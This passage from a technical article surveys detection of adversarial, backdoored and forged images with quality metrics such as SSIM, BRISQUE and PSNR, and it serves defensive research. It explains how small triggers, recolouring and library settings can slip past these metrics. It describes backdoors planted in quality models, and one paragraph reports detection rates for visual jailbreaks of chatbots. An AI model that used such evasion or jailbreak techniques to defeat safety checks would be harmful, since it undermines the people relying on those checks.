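|---|---:|---:|
| Photographs with the universal perturbation | 4.21% | 65.95% |
| Photographs with ordinary distortions | 48.16% | 65.81% |
| Fooling images, evolutionary method | 54.11% | 78.29% |
| Fooling images, gradient method | 96.70% | 99.64% |

The universal perturbation was the only alteration in the classifier's training data, so the other three rows are results on unseen alterations. The classifier wrongly flagged 8.57% of the clean photographs.

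The 65.95% understates how well the detector protected the model. ResNet-152 still classified 55.42% of the perturbed photographs correctly, so many of these attacks failed. Among the perturbed photographs that the detector accepted, the model was right 85.22% of the time. If the test images were typical of the whole set, about 45 of every 100 perturbed photographs misled the model, and the detector accepted about 5 of those. It therefore caught nearly nine in ten successful attacks, but it also rejected almost half of the perturbed photographs that the model would have classified correctly.

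Feng and Cai did not report a detector that used only the class probabilities, so it is unclear how much the quality rating contributed. They also built their quality network on the frozen layers of ResNet-152, the model that the perturbation was made to disrupt. Part of the drop in predicted quality may therefore come from disrupting those layers and have little to do with how the pictures look.

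### Using the statistics directly

In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) computed the 18 natural scene statistics at the image's original size and gave them, rather than a quality score, to a support vector machine. This classifier looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. For each of three datasets, they trained it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images.

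All the adversarial images in the training set came from one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error. The tests also included two attacks absent from the training set. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a similar alteration in a single step, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that causes an error.

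The detector caught every adversarial image in MNIST and CIFAR-10. In Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, it caught all the FGSM and PGD images and 98% of the Carlini–Wagner ones. The false positive rates were 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.3%, and the AUROC was about 0.997 or higher throughout.

These results are far better than Feng and Cai's, but the two teams used different attacks and images. Kherchouche and colleagues tested only alterations that had misled the model. For the colour images, they allowed changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 grey levels out of 255. Changing every pixel by that amount gives an MSE of about 59, more than a hundred times that of a message hidden in all the last digits. A detector that is nearly perfect at this strength could still miss much fainter changes.

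The features work on MNIST even though handwritten digits on a blank background are hardly natural images. A classifier trained on clean and altered digits only needs the two groups to differ consistently, whether or not the clean ones follow a bell curve. A faint pattern is easy to detect on a blank background because the normalized values there would otherwise be zero.

### Wider sets of features

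*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 51 features. Nine describe how the image's energy is spread over coarse and fine detail, and 39 describe the strength and direction of its edges, mostly through a histogram of 36 directions. Two measure edge density and the response to texture filters, and the last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images. Like BRISQUE's features, these are statistics computed from one image alone, though none is a quality score.

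Yang and colleagues used ImageNet pictures and four sources of adversarial examples: FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and the ready-made DAmageNet collection. They used 3,000 adversarial images from each source, with an equal number of clean ones. They compared a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. When the training and test images came from the same source, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%.

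The results varied more on unseen attacks. The lowest accuracy was 86.17%, for the neural network trained on Carlini–Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUROC there was 0.992, so it ranked nearly all the adversarial images above the clean ones, but the threshold it had learned from Carlini–Wagner images did not suit DAmageNet. A user with a few examples of the new attack could recover much of the lost accuracy by adjusting the threshold.

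Yang and colleagues name XGBoost as the best classifier on unseen attacks, with the highest AUROC and an average accuracy of about 95%. The support vector machine had a higher average accuracy, about 97%. Two detectors that examine the attacked model's behaviour averaged between 82% and 86%.

They also tested visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. Detection accuracy was 86.82% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, 94.83% at 64 levels and 98.20% with no limit. As with hidden messages, fainter changes were harder to detect.

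The paper includes a proof that a flat boundary can separate clean from adversarial images if the alteration moves the features further than clean images vary among themselves. However, the proof constructs this boundary from one clean image and its altered copy. Such a boundary exists whenever the two differ at all, and it may fail for every other image. The support for a single boundary that works for all images therefore comes from the experiments.

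Related statistics have also helped detect fake images. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* uses an image's noise residual, what remains after subtracting a smoothed version of the image. It argues that attackers mostly change simple statistics and leave others, such as kurtosis (the heaviness of the tails), largely untouched. Adding these statistics to a leading detector raised its accuracy under attack from 81.9% to 97.15%.

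### Unusual statistics without tampering

All these detectors assume that tampering makes an image's statistics unusual. Even when it does, unusual statistics don't prove tampering. Mittal and colleagues designed their features to detect noise, blur and compression, which are also common in untampered images. They also show that the normalized values of a computer-generated image do not follow the bell curve, and they excluded that image when testing BRISQUE on a second database.

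Feng and Cai's combined detector flagged 65.81% of the photographs with ordinary distortions, almost exactly the same share as for the adversarial ones. This suited their purpose of rejecting any image the classifier would probably get wrong. In a search for tampering, all those flagged for ordinary distortions would be false alarms.

Generated images raise the same difficulty. *Perceptual Classifiers* (2025) trained classifiers on the internal features of quality models to tell generated images from real ones, then blurred and compressed the test images. Classifiers using features from one quality model, CONTRIQUE, were especially vulnerable to these distortions. Those using features from another, ReIQA, handled blur best but did worse than existing detectors on JPEG compression.

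When tampering is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose one in 1,000 uploaded images is adversarial and a detector catches all of them with a false positive rate of 2%, as Kherchouche and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. Among 1,000 uploads, it would flag the one adversarial image and about 20 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. If many of the uploads were noisy or heavily compressed, that share could be even lower.

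A normal score also doesn't prove that an image is clean. *NatADiff* (2025) used a generative model to make adversarial images and compared several such methods on BRISQUE, NIQE and the learned quality metric TReS. It concludes that its method can produce adversarial images of high visual quality. These detectors look for changes such as a faint pattern added to an existing image, and an attacker who generates a whole new image doesn't have to add one.

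The model's response may help separate harmless noise from an attack. *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) compared statistics of a classifier's output for clean, noisy and adversarial images. A statistical test distinguished the adversarial images but found no significant difference between the clean and the harmlessly noisy ones. This doesn't prove that those two groups were identical, but it supports Feng and Cai's decision to combine image quality with the model's own probabilities, at least when the defender has access to the model.

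### When the quality model is the target

Many newer no-reference metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings, and attackers can mislead them just as they can mislead image classifiers. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, 2024) gives examples in which changes that people cannot see greatly shift a model's score.

*Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 learned metrics against nine attacks designed to raise their scores. All 15 were vulnerable. On a scale where scores before the attack ran from 0 to 1, the average rise ranged from 0.10 for MANIQA, the most resistant metric, to 2.59 for the least resistant. Many of the more resistant metrics crop or resize the image before scoring it.

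Attackers can use weaknesses in no-reference metrics to manipulate search rankings and benchmark results, so *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 defences. It tests them on nine no-reference metrics against 14 attacks, and in some tests the attacks take the defence into account.

A quality model can also contain a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who poisons some of the training images can later push the model's score up or down by a chosen amount. As with other backdoors, checking the model's accuracy on clean images would not reveal the backdoor.

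If a detector flags images with low quality scores, an attacker who can raise the score can get a manipulated image accepted. Lowering the scores of clean images would instead cause so many false alarms that reviewers make the detector less sensitive or stop checking. The quality model that produces the scores could itself already be poisoned.

The 18 natural scene statistics are safer in this respect because they come from fixed formulas, with no training data for an attacker to poison. But the classifier that uses them and BRISQUE's regressor both learn from data, so they need training images from a trusted source. Fixed formulas also don't protect against an adaptive attacker, who can compute the same statistics and look for a manipulation that leaves them nearly unchanged. A learned quality score can still be useful as one feature among several, as long as the detector never accepts an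 image on that score alone.

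## Calculating how far a small change moves a metric

A trigger can replace every pixel it covers and still barely change a metric that averages over the whole image. A designer can use the formulas for PSNR and SSIM to estimate the change in each before running any experiments.

### Averaging over the windows

When SSIM is calculated in 7×7 windows on a 224×224 image, a common input size for classifiers, the window fits in 218 positions along each side, so the image has 218², or 47,524, windows. According to *Image Thresholding* (2026), 7 is the default window size in scikit-image, a widely used Python library. A 15×15 trigger away from the border overlaps the window at 15 + 7 − 1 = 21 positions in each direction, so it touches 21², or 441, windows, less than 1% of the total.

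Now compare the triggered image with its clean original. The untouched windows all score 1. Even if every touched window scores 0, the mean SSIM is

$$\frac{47{,}524-441}{47{,}524}=0.991$$

A trigger that swaps light and dark can push window scores below 0, but even if all 441 windows scored −1, the mean would still be 0.981.

Many triggers would lower the mean SSIM less. Suppose the trigger is a white square on a plain wall of grey level 120. The 81 windows wholly inside the square score 0.77, because they are flat in both versions and differ only in brightness. The 360 windows that cross its border score between 0.01 and 0.14. The mean SSIM is 0.992.

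The largest possible change to a pixel is 255 levels, from black to white. If all 225 trigger pixels change by that much, the MSE is 225 × 255²/50,176, or 291.6, and the PSNR is 23.5 dB.

A harmless exposure adjustment can give nearly the same two scores. Brightening a uniform image of grey level 120 by 17 levels gives an MSE of 17², or 289, and a PSNR of 23.5 dB. The contrast and pattern terms of SSIM stay at 1, and the brightness term is

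$$l=\frac{2(120)(137)+6.5}{120^2+137^2+6.5}=0.991$$

With only the PSNR and the mean SSIM, nobody could tell the brightened image from the one with the trigger.

The trigger's position affects SSIM but not PSNR. A 15×15 trigger touches 225 windows in a corner (15 in each direction), compared with 441 in the interior, so a corner trigger can't lower the mean SSIM below 0.995 unless some windows score below 0. Position has a larger effect in small images. A 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has 676 windows, and a 3×3 trigger touches 81 of them in the interior or 9 in a corner. If the touched windows score 0, the mean SSIM is 0.880 for the interior trigger and 0.987 for the corner trigger.

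The same dilution occurs outside security. *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* (2026) uses SSIM to compare reconstructed objects with the real ones. The plain background counted as much as the object and kept the score high even for poor reconstructions, so the researchers gave background windows a weight of 0. They could do this because they knew where the object was, but someone searching for a trigger doesn't know which windows to keep.

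### Dark and smooth areas count for more

Where the windows are the same size, the loss in each depends on what was already there. Rearranging the SSIM formula gives

$$1-l=\frac{(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1},\qquad 1-cs=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-y)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x-y)$ is the variance of the pixel differences. The two numerators add up to the window's MSE. SSIM is thus close to an MSE that has been divided, window by window, by the brightness and contrast of the picture. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the index, cites earlier work that found a very strong statistical relationship between SSIM and MSE calculated over the same windows. A detector that uses both therefore gets less new information than their different names suggest.

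The second formula explains how texture hides a change. Add independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to a flat window. The noise has a variance of 4, so the average SSIM is about

$$\frac{58.5}{4+58.5}=0.94$$

In a window whose own variance is 400, the same noise gives

$$\frac{2(400)+58.5}{400+404+58.5}=0.995$$

The loss is about 14 times smaller, although the PSNR is 42.1 dB in both cases. A window that is half grey level 100 and half grey level 140 also has a variance of 400, so an ordinary edge can hide noise as gravel or foliage does. *Understanding SSIM* shows this in a computer-generated scene with equally strong noise on both sides of an edge. The window scores are high in a wide band along the edge, wherever the window overlaps it.

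The effect of a brightness change also depends on the starting brightness. Adding 17 levels to a uniform image lowers SSIM by 0.009 at grey level 120 but by 0.163 at grey level 20. The effect is extreme near black. A black image and one of grey level 2 look almost identical, but their SSIM is 0.62. The same two-level difference near white gives an SSIM above 0.9999.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defends dividing by brightness and contrast as a model of human vision, which is less sensitive to a change against a stronger background. *Understanding SSIM* objects that this property of vision concerns a mark and its background in one image, not the difference between two images.

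The same analysis produced negative SSIM scores with a pattern that people can hardly see. It compared two versions of an image, one with 6 grey levels alternately added and subtracted in a fine checkerboard, and the other with the opposite checkerboard. In a flat area, each window scores about −0.10. Such a pattern across the whole image would greatly lower the mean SSIM, while a visible object pasted over a small area might leave it above 0.99.

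In *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation*, Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2024) distorted 100 brain scans in 11 ways, at five strengths each. One distortion mirrored part of one half of the brain onto the other, which could add or remove a tumour. The table below gives median scores across all five strengths. The last column shows how well a program's outline of the tumour in the distorted scan overlapped the program's outline in the original.

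| Distortion | SSIM | Tumour overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform brightness shift | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Mirrored brain tissue | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.93 |

SSIM fell furthest for the brightness shift, which did not affect the tumour outlines. The scans had black backgrounds, where SSIM is most sensitive to such a shift. Dohmen and colleagues also calculated these scores without adjusting the images to a common brightness scale. The mirrored tissue mattered far more medically, but it occupied only part of the scan and resembled the tissue it replaced.

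### From a shift to a detection rate

With the clean original for comparison, a drop of 0.01 is easy to see. Without it, the drop has to stand out from the differences between clean images. Suppose that the clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a trigger lowers every score by $\delta$ without changing the spread. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \mathrm{TPR}_{1\%}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}-2.33\right)$$

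where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, and $\mathrm{TPR}_{1\%}$ is the true positive rate at a threshold that flags 1% of clean images.

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.11$, the AUROC is about 0.53, barely above chance. The detector catches about 1.3% of triggered images while flagging 1% of clean ones. Catching half of the triggered images at that false positive rate would require a shift of about 0.26. If every window the trigger touches scored 0, a shift that large would take a trigger of roughly 104×104 pixels, more than a fifth of the image.

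These figures are illustrative, not experimental. Real SSIM scores can't exceed 1, so their distribution isn't exactly normal. A designer has to measure their spread for the intended images and comparison method.

The shift of 0.01 also comes from a comparison with the clean original, which makes detection easier. If the detector instead compares the suspect image with a blurred copy of itself, both contain the trigger. A light blur changes nothing inside a solid white square, away from its border, so the windows there score 1. If the square covers gravel whose windows scored 0.7 against their blurred copy, those windows now score higher. The trigger could therefore raise the mean SSIM and make the image look less suspicious.

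### Keeping the lowest window scores

The trigger and the brightening that gave the same mean SSIM have very different window scores. The trigger leaves 441 windows at 0 and the rest at 1, while the brightening leaves every window at 0.991. Other ways of summarizing the windows can separate them:

| Summary of the window scores | Trigger | Brightening |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.991 |
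| 0.5th percentile | 0 | 0.991 |
| 1st percentile | 1 | 0.991 |
| Five-number average | 0.80 | 0.991 |

Venkataramanan and colleagues tested several methods, including the five-number average, which is the mean of the minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. The minimum counts for a fifth of the result, no matter how small the damaged area is.

A low percentile of the window scores detects the trigger only if the trigger lowers enough scores to reach that percentile. The 1st percentile is roughly the 475th-lowest score, but this trigger produces only 441 low scores, so the 1st percentile misses it. The 0.5th percentile is roughly the 238th-lowest score, so it detects the trigger. If the same trigger were in a corner, it would overlap only 225 windows, and the 0.5th percentile would miss it too.

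The minimum misses neither, but it causes more false alarms. When the comparison image is a processed copy, clean images also have low-scoring windows, and a single one is enough to flag the image. A 224×224 image divides into 1,024 separate 7×7 windows. If each has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold in a clean image, and the windows are independent, the chance that at least one does is

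$$1-0.999^{1024}=0.64$$

A threshold that looks strict for a single window would therefore flag 64% of clean images. To flag only 1%, the designer would have to lower the threshold until only about one clean window in 100,000 fell below it. To be flagged, a trigger would then have to score lower than nearly all the naturally low-scoring windows in clean images. The exact numbers would differ for real photographs because neighbouring windows are not independent.

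A full map of the window scores also keeps their positions, so a program can check whether the low scores are clustered, as they would be for a patch, or scattered along natural edges. The SSIM function documented in Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)* has an option to return this map.

Work on human ratings gives little guidance on which summary to choose. Venkataramanan and colleagues found that giving extra weight to the lowest percentiles predicted ratings worse than the plain mean did on all four of their image and video databases. But most of the distortions in those databases, such as compression, blur and noise, affected the whole picture, and a summary that works well for them may not work well for finding a small patch.

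### Software settings that change the score

Two programs can give different SSIM values for the same pair of images. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared about a dozen versions at their default settings. On a standard collection of distorted photographs, the rank correlation between SSIM scores and viewers' ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. They attributed the best results to versions that shrink large images before scoring them.

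Shrinking also affects what a detector can find. These versions don't resize a 224×224 image, but they shrink a photograph whose shorter side is 1,024 pixels by a factor of four. If the program averages pixels as it shrinks the image, a fine black-and-white checkerboard turns plain grey, while a solid square remains visible.

The mean SSIM also depends on the size and spacing of the windows. With 11×11 windows, the 15×15 trigger touches 625 of 45,796 windows, so if SSIM is zero in all of those, the mean falls to 0.986 instead of 0.991. The video program FFmpeg uses 8×8 windows spaced four pixels apart, which makes 3,025 windows for a 224×224 image. The trigger touches 25, 30 or 36 of them, depending on how it lines up with the grid, so moving it by one pixel can change the score. Some programs also extend the image beyond its border, which increases the effect of a corner trigger on the mean.

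Most versions of SSIM use only brightness. With typical weights of 0.30 for red, 0.59 for green and 0.11 for blue, the neutral grey (120, 120, 120) and the reddish colour (179, 90, 120) both convert to grey level 120. A trigger that recoloured grey pixels in this way would leave SSIM at exactly 1. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of visibly different colours that score about 0.99. FFmpeg includes colour but gives brightness 80% of the weight and each of two colour channels 10%. Even if a 15×15 trigger that changed only colour brought both colour scores to 0 in all 441 windows of the earlier example, the combined mean would be 0.998.

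The easiest setting to get wrong is $L$, the range of possible pixel values. Many programs store images on a scale from 0 to 1, for which $L$ should be 1. Leaving it at 255 makes the constants much larger than the pixel values, so an all-black image compared with an all-white one scores 0.87 instead of 0.0001. Dohmen and colleagues report that scikit-image assumes values from −1 to 1 for images stored as decimals, so its default $L$ is 2. On an image scaled from 0 to 1, that default makes the constants four times too large, and the flat window with faint noise scores 0.98 instead of 0.94.

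Another library, torchmetrics, calculates $L$ from the two images by default, according to Dohmen and colleagues. A trigger can then change the scores of windows it doesn't touch. If a dark picture has values from 0 to 100, adding one white patch raises $L$ from 100 to 255 and multiplies the constants by 6.5. Larger constants push the scores of all the other windows towards 1. A detector should use the same $L$ for every image, and anyone who reports a threshold should also report $L$, the window and the colour conversion.

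### How the scores compare with what people see

Attackers usually want a change that people won't notice, so researchers have tested whether metrics predict what people see in adversarial examples. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet pictures, making 360 adversarial examples. Eighteen people saw each one beside its original and rated the difference from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The team compared the average ratings with 15 quality metrics and with three simple distances that attackers often use as limits:

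| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| MAD (a model of human vision) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| Number of changed pixels | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that quality metrics should replace the simple distances. There is a strong case for replacing the largest pixel change, which is the same whether one pixel or every pixel changes by the same amount. The case is weaker for Euclidean distance, which ranked the images better than SSIM did. Euclidean distance and PSNR have equal rank correlations because, for images of the same size, each can be calculated from the other.

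The correlations are also high partly because the attacks ranged from invisible to very annoying, and almost any measure of pixel change can separate those extremes. An attacker makes faint changes, for which the ratings differ little.

In *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images* (2022), Clements and Lao asked 86 people to rate adversarial images from 1 (best) to 5. One of their methods limits changes in smooth areas, where noise is easier to see than in textured ones. On ImageNet, its images had an average rating of 1.58 and an SSIM of 0.975, compared with 2.24 and 0.958 for a standard attack. But the metrics did not always match the ratings. A second method was rated better than a third, 1.67 against 1.94, despite a lower SSIM and PSNR.

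The agreement largely disappears when attackers recolour or redraw parts of a picture instead of adding faint noise. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people judge whether images looked real or modified. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use image generators, then compared the ratings with 15 full-reference metrics. No metric tracked the ratings reliably across all six attacks. For SemAdv, a recolouring attack, SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.071 with the ratings, the lowest of the 15, while the best metric reached 0.459.

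The results may differ from those of 2019 partly because the studies asked viewers different questions. Fezza and colleagues asked how visible the change was beside the original, while Fazlija and colleagues asked whether the image looked real. A redrawn background can look like an ordinary photograph and still get a poor full-reference score, because almost every pixel may differ from the original.

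## Training a classifier on several metrics: edited photographs and synthetic faces

Someone who pastes a figure into a photograph may have to enlarge it, adjust its contrast, blur its outline and save the result as a new JPEG. These steps affect different metrics, so detectors of edited photographs usually combine several metrics in a classifier.

### Why one metric rarely suffices

The table gives three simple measurements of a row of eight pixels before and after four edits. The row crosses an edge, with four pixels at grey level 100 followed by four at 140. The contrast edit moves every pixel 20% further from the mean. The blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The noise alternately adds and subtracts 2.

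| Version of the row | Mean | Largest step between neighbours | Sum of all steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Brightened by 10 | 130 | 40 | 40 |
| Contrast raised | 120 | 48 | 48 |
| Blurred | 120 | 20 | 40 |
| Noise added | 120 | 44 | 68 |

Only the brightening changes the mean. Every other edit changes the largest step, and all of those except the blur also change the sum of the steps. Together, the three measurements give each edit its own pattern. But an untouched photograph could contain a row with a mean of 120 and a single edge of 48 levels, which would match the contrast edit exactly.

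Real metrics differ in similar ways. In the 2002 comparison by Avcıbaş and colleagues, MSE responded mainly to noise. The metrics that responded most to compression artefacts were based on spectral phase, on differences at several scales, and on squared error filtered to imitate human vision.

If every picture responded identically, a program could work backwards from the scores to the edits. Suppose metric A rises by 1 for each unit of blur and by 4 for each unit of noise, while metric B rises by 3 and by 1. If A has risen by 6 and B by 7, the amounts of blur $b$ and noise $n$ satisfy

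$$b+4n=6,\qquad 3b+n=7$$

so $b=2$ and $n=1$. Metric A alone would fit six units of blur just as well. The calculation needs the scores from before the edit, however, and an inspector has only the scores from after it. A classifier has to learn from many examples which combinations of scores are typical of edited pictures.

### From scores to a decision

The classifier receives each image as a list of scores, called a feature vector. The scores must first be put on a common scale, usually by subtracting each metric's average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose two images differ by 50 in MSE and by 0.3 in SSIM. Without scaling, their squared distance is $50^2+0.3^2$, or 2,500.09, almost all of it from MSE. If the standard deviations are 40 and 0.1, the scaled differences are 1.25 and 3, and SSIM contributes more than MSE.

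Avcıbaş and colleagues detected hidden messages with a regression that adds up the scores with fixed weights. A weighted sum can count either high or low values of a metric as suspicious, but not both. In the table, blur lowers the largest step from 40 to 20, and the contrast edit raises it from 40 to 48. A decision tree can catch both edits by flagging values below 30 or above 42.

A support vector machine can do it too, by comparing a new image with the training images. With a common choice of similarity measure, its score for a feature vector $x$ is

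$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,y_i\,\exp\!\left(-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2\right)+b$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image's feature vector, $y_i$ is 1 if that image was edited and −1 if it was not, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. Training sets the weights $a_i$, most of which are often zero, and the constant $b$. An image whose scores resemble those of edited examples gets a positive result. Because the program is flexible, it can fit peculiarities of the training images when there are many metrics and few images.

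### Detecting the processing behind a forgery

Memon and colleagues, the group behind the hidden-message detector, applied quality metrics to edited photographs in *A classifier design for detecting image manipulations* (2004). They assumed that a forger has to process an image before doctoring it, and that the processing leaves a measurable distortion. They devised a new measure of the distortion between an original and a processed image, and trained classifiers on it to distinguish the two. They then tested whether a suspicious part of a picture had undergone a particular operation or combination of operations, and reported high accuracy.

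A measurement of processing must not depend on the picture's content, and the row of pixels shows one way to achieve that. When the unedited row is blurred, the squared changes add up to 200. A second blur gives a sum of 25, one eighth as much. If the edge were 80 levels high instead of 40, both sums would be four times larger, but their ratio would still be 8. For a row that had already been blurred once, the sums are 25 and 10.9, a ratio of 2.3 at any edge height. The ratio therefore distinguishes a sharp edge of 40 levels from a blurred edge of 113, even though both give about the same first sum. It wouldn't distinguish software blur from poor focus.

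Testing one part of a picture also makes the result easier to interpret. If a figure has been enlarged but its surroundings have not, someone probably added it from elsewhere. If the whole picture has been enlarged, someone may only have wanted a larger copy.

### Adding other forensic features

*Image manipulation detection* (Bayram, Avcibas and colleagues, 2006) combined quality metrics with wavelet statistics like those of Lyu and Farid and with comparisons between bit planes. A bit plane is a black-and-white image made from one binary digit of every pixel value. An earlier paper by the group, *Image Manipulation Detection with Binary Similarity Measures*, used bit planes alone to detect Photoshop edits, on the premise that doctoring changes the correlation between neighbouring planes and the texture within them.

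Bit planes can help detect increased contrast. Multiplying whole-number grey levels by 1.2 and rounding the results changes levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. This leaves level 3 and every sixth level after it empty. If all the original levels were equally common, the last binary digit would now be 1 in 40% of pixels instead of 50%. An untouched photograph with naturally high contrast would not have these gaps, so bit planes help distinguish it from an edited one, which the three measurements in the table could not do.

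Enlarging an image leaves a different trace. If a program enlarges the row of pixels 100, 140, 120 by inserting the average of each neighbouring pair, the row becomes 100, 120, 140, 130, 120. Every second pixel is now exactly halfway between its neighbours. *A bibliography on blind methods for identifying image forgery* (Mahdian and Saic, 2010) lists several detectors that look for such periodic patterns. It also lists a detector by Zhen Zhang and colleagues that combines quality features with statistics of an image's frequency coefficients to find splicing, in which a forger pastes part of one image into another.

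Bayram and colleagues examined two ways to combine evidence. In feature fusion, a single classifier receives all the features in one long vector. In decision fusion, several classifiers each reach a verdict and a rule combines the verdicts. Suppose three detectors each catch 80% of edited images and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Edited images flagged | Clean images flagged |
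|---|---:|---:|
| One detector alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two of the three | 89.6% | 0.7% |

The two-of-three rule helps less than it appears to because the detectors' errors are rarely independent. If a messaging service recompresses a clean photograph, all three detectors may flag it, and the vote then does not prevent the false alarm. With feature fusion, a classifier can learn how the features vary together if its training set includes recompressed clean photographs.

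The 2006 study covered both controlled manipulations, where the researchers choose the edit, and uncontrolled ones. Uncontrolled manipulations are harder for a detector trained on known operations, because a real forger may apply several operations at unknown strengths to only one part of the picture and then retouch the traces.

### Fake biometrics and swapped faces

Biometrics researchers developed similar classifiers to detect attempts to deceive a face, iris or fingerprint scanner with a fake, such as a printed photograph or an artificial finger. *Image Quality Assessment for Fake Biometric Detection* (2014) proposed using image quality to tell such fakes from a live person, with one software method for all three kinds of scanner. A fake often involves an extra step, such as printing, display on a screen or moulding, which can soften detail or add glare.

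Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, treated face-swapped video as the same problem. They picked 16 pairs of similar-looking people from VidTIMIT, a collection of videos of 43 people reciting short phrases under controlled conditions. They swapped the faces within each pair using open-source software, making 320 videos with a low-quality model and 320 with a better one. They then trained a support vector machine on 129 quality features, including blurriness, glare and signal-to-noise ratio, and averaged its scores over 20 frames of each video. No person appeared in both the training and the test videos.

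The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of swapped videos missed equals the share of genuine videos flagged. The last column shows how many genuine videos each detector flagged at a threshold that caught 90% of the swaps.

| Detector | Swaps | Equal error rate | Genuine videos flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Match between lips and speech | Low quality | 41.8% | 81.67% |
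| Raw pixels, linear classifier | Low quality | 39.48% | 78.10% |
| Quality features, linear classifier | Low quality | 20.52% | 66.67% |
| Quality features, support vector machine | Low quality | 3.33% | 0.95% |
| Quality features, support vector machine | High quality | 8.97% | 9.05% |

The third and fourth rows use the same features, but Korshunov and Marcel reduced them to two weighted sums before applying the linear classifier. These sums kept 95% of the variation between images. Much of that variation may have come from differences between people or from features with large units, and the traces of swapping may have been in the discarded 5%. The classifiers also differed, so the reduction may not explain the whole gap between the rows.

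Higher-quality swaps nearly tripled the detector's equal error rate, but they were hardly better at fooling face recognition. Facenet, a leading recognition system at the time, accepted 94.38% of the low-quality swaps and 95.00% of the high-quality ones as the person they imitated. For another system, VGG, the share fell from 88.75% to 85.62%. A swap can therefore fool face recognition despite visible flaws, and a detector that relies on those flaws may lose accuracy as face-swapping software improves.

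The two sets of swaps differed in several ways. The better model produced faces of 128×128 pixels instead of 64×64, and it trained on twice as many frames for about three times as long. Its software also aligned the faces by their landmarks and matched their lighting to the target video. The experiment can't show which of these differences made detection harder.

The error rates would probably be higher on other videos. Korshunov and Marcel had too little data to choose thresholds on a separate set, so they set the thresholds for both error measures on the test videos. They also didn't test a second face-swapping program. Nor did they test genuine videos that had been blended and saved in the same way without a swap, so the features may have responded partly to that processing.

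### Quality scores on unfamiliar generators

A test on face morphs gives some idea of how well quality scores carry over to other software. A morph blends portraits of two people so that either can pass as the person in a passport photo. *Face Morphing Attacks and Face Image Quality* (2022) used individual quality scores to detect morphs, without training on morphs. Two of the scores, MagFace and SER-FIQ, estimate how useful a portrait is for face recognition.

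The researchers set each threshold to flag 20% of the genuine portraits in one dataset, then applied it to the other datasets. The table gives the average of two error rates: the share of morphs missed and the share of genuine portraits flagged. OpenCV morphs come from conventional image-processing software, while StyleGAN 2 and MorGAN are neural networks that generate images.

| Portrait collection | Morphing method | MagFace | SER-FIQ |
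|---|---|---:|---:|
| FRLL | OpenCV | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| FRLL | StyleGAN 2 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| FERET | OpenCV | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| FERET | StyleGAN 2 | 16.8% | 35.1% |
| FRGC | OpenCV | 31.5% | 54.0% |
| FRGC | StyleGAN 2 | 17.4% | 32.6% |
| MorGAN | OpenCV | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MorGAN | MorGAN | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 15 tests | | 28.2% | 46.3% |

In the first three collections, both scores detected StyleGAN 2 morphs better than OpenCV ones. On the OpenCV morphs, SER-FIQ did little better than guessing, which gives an error of 50%. Testing only on StyleGAN 2 morphs would have made both scores look far better than they were.

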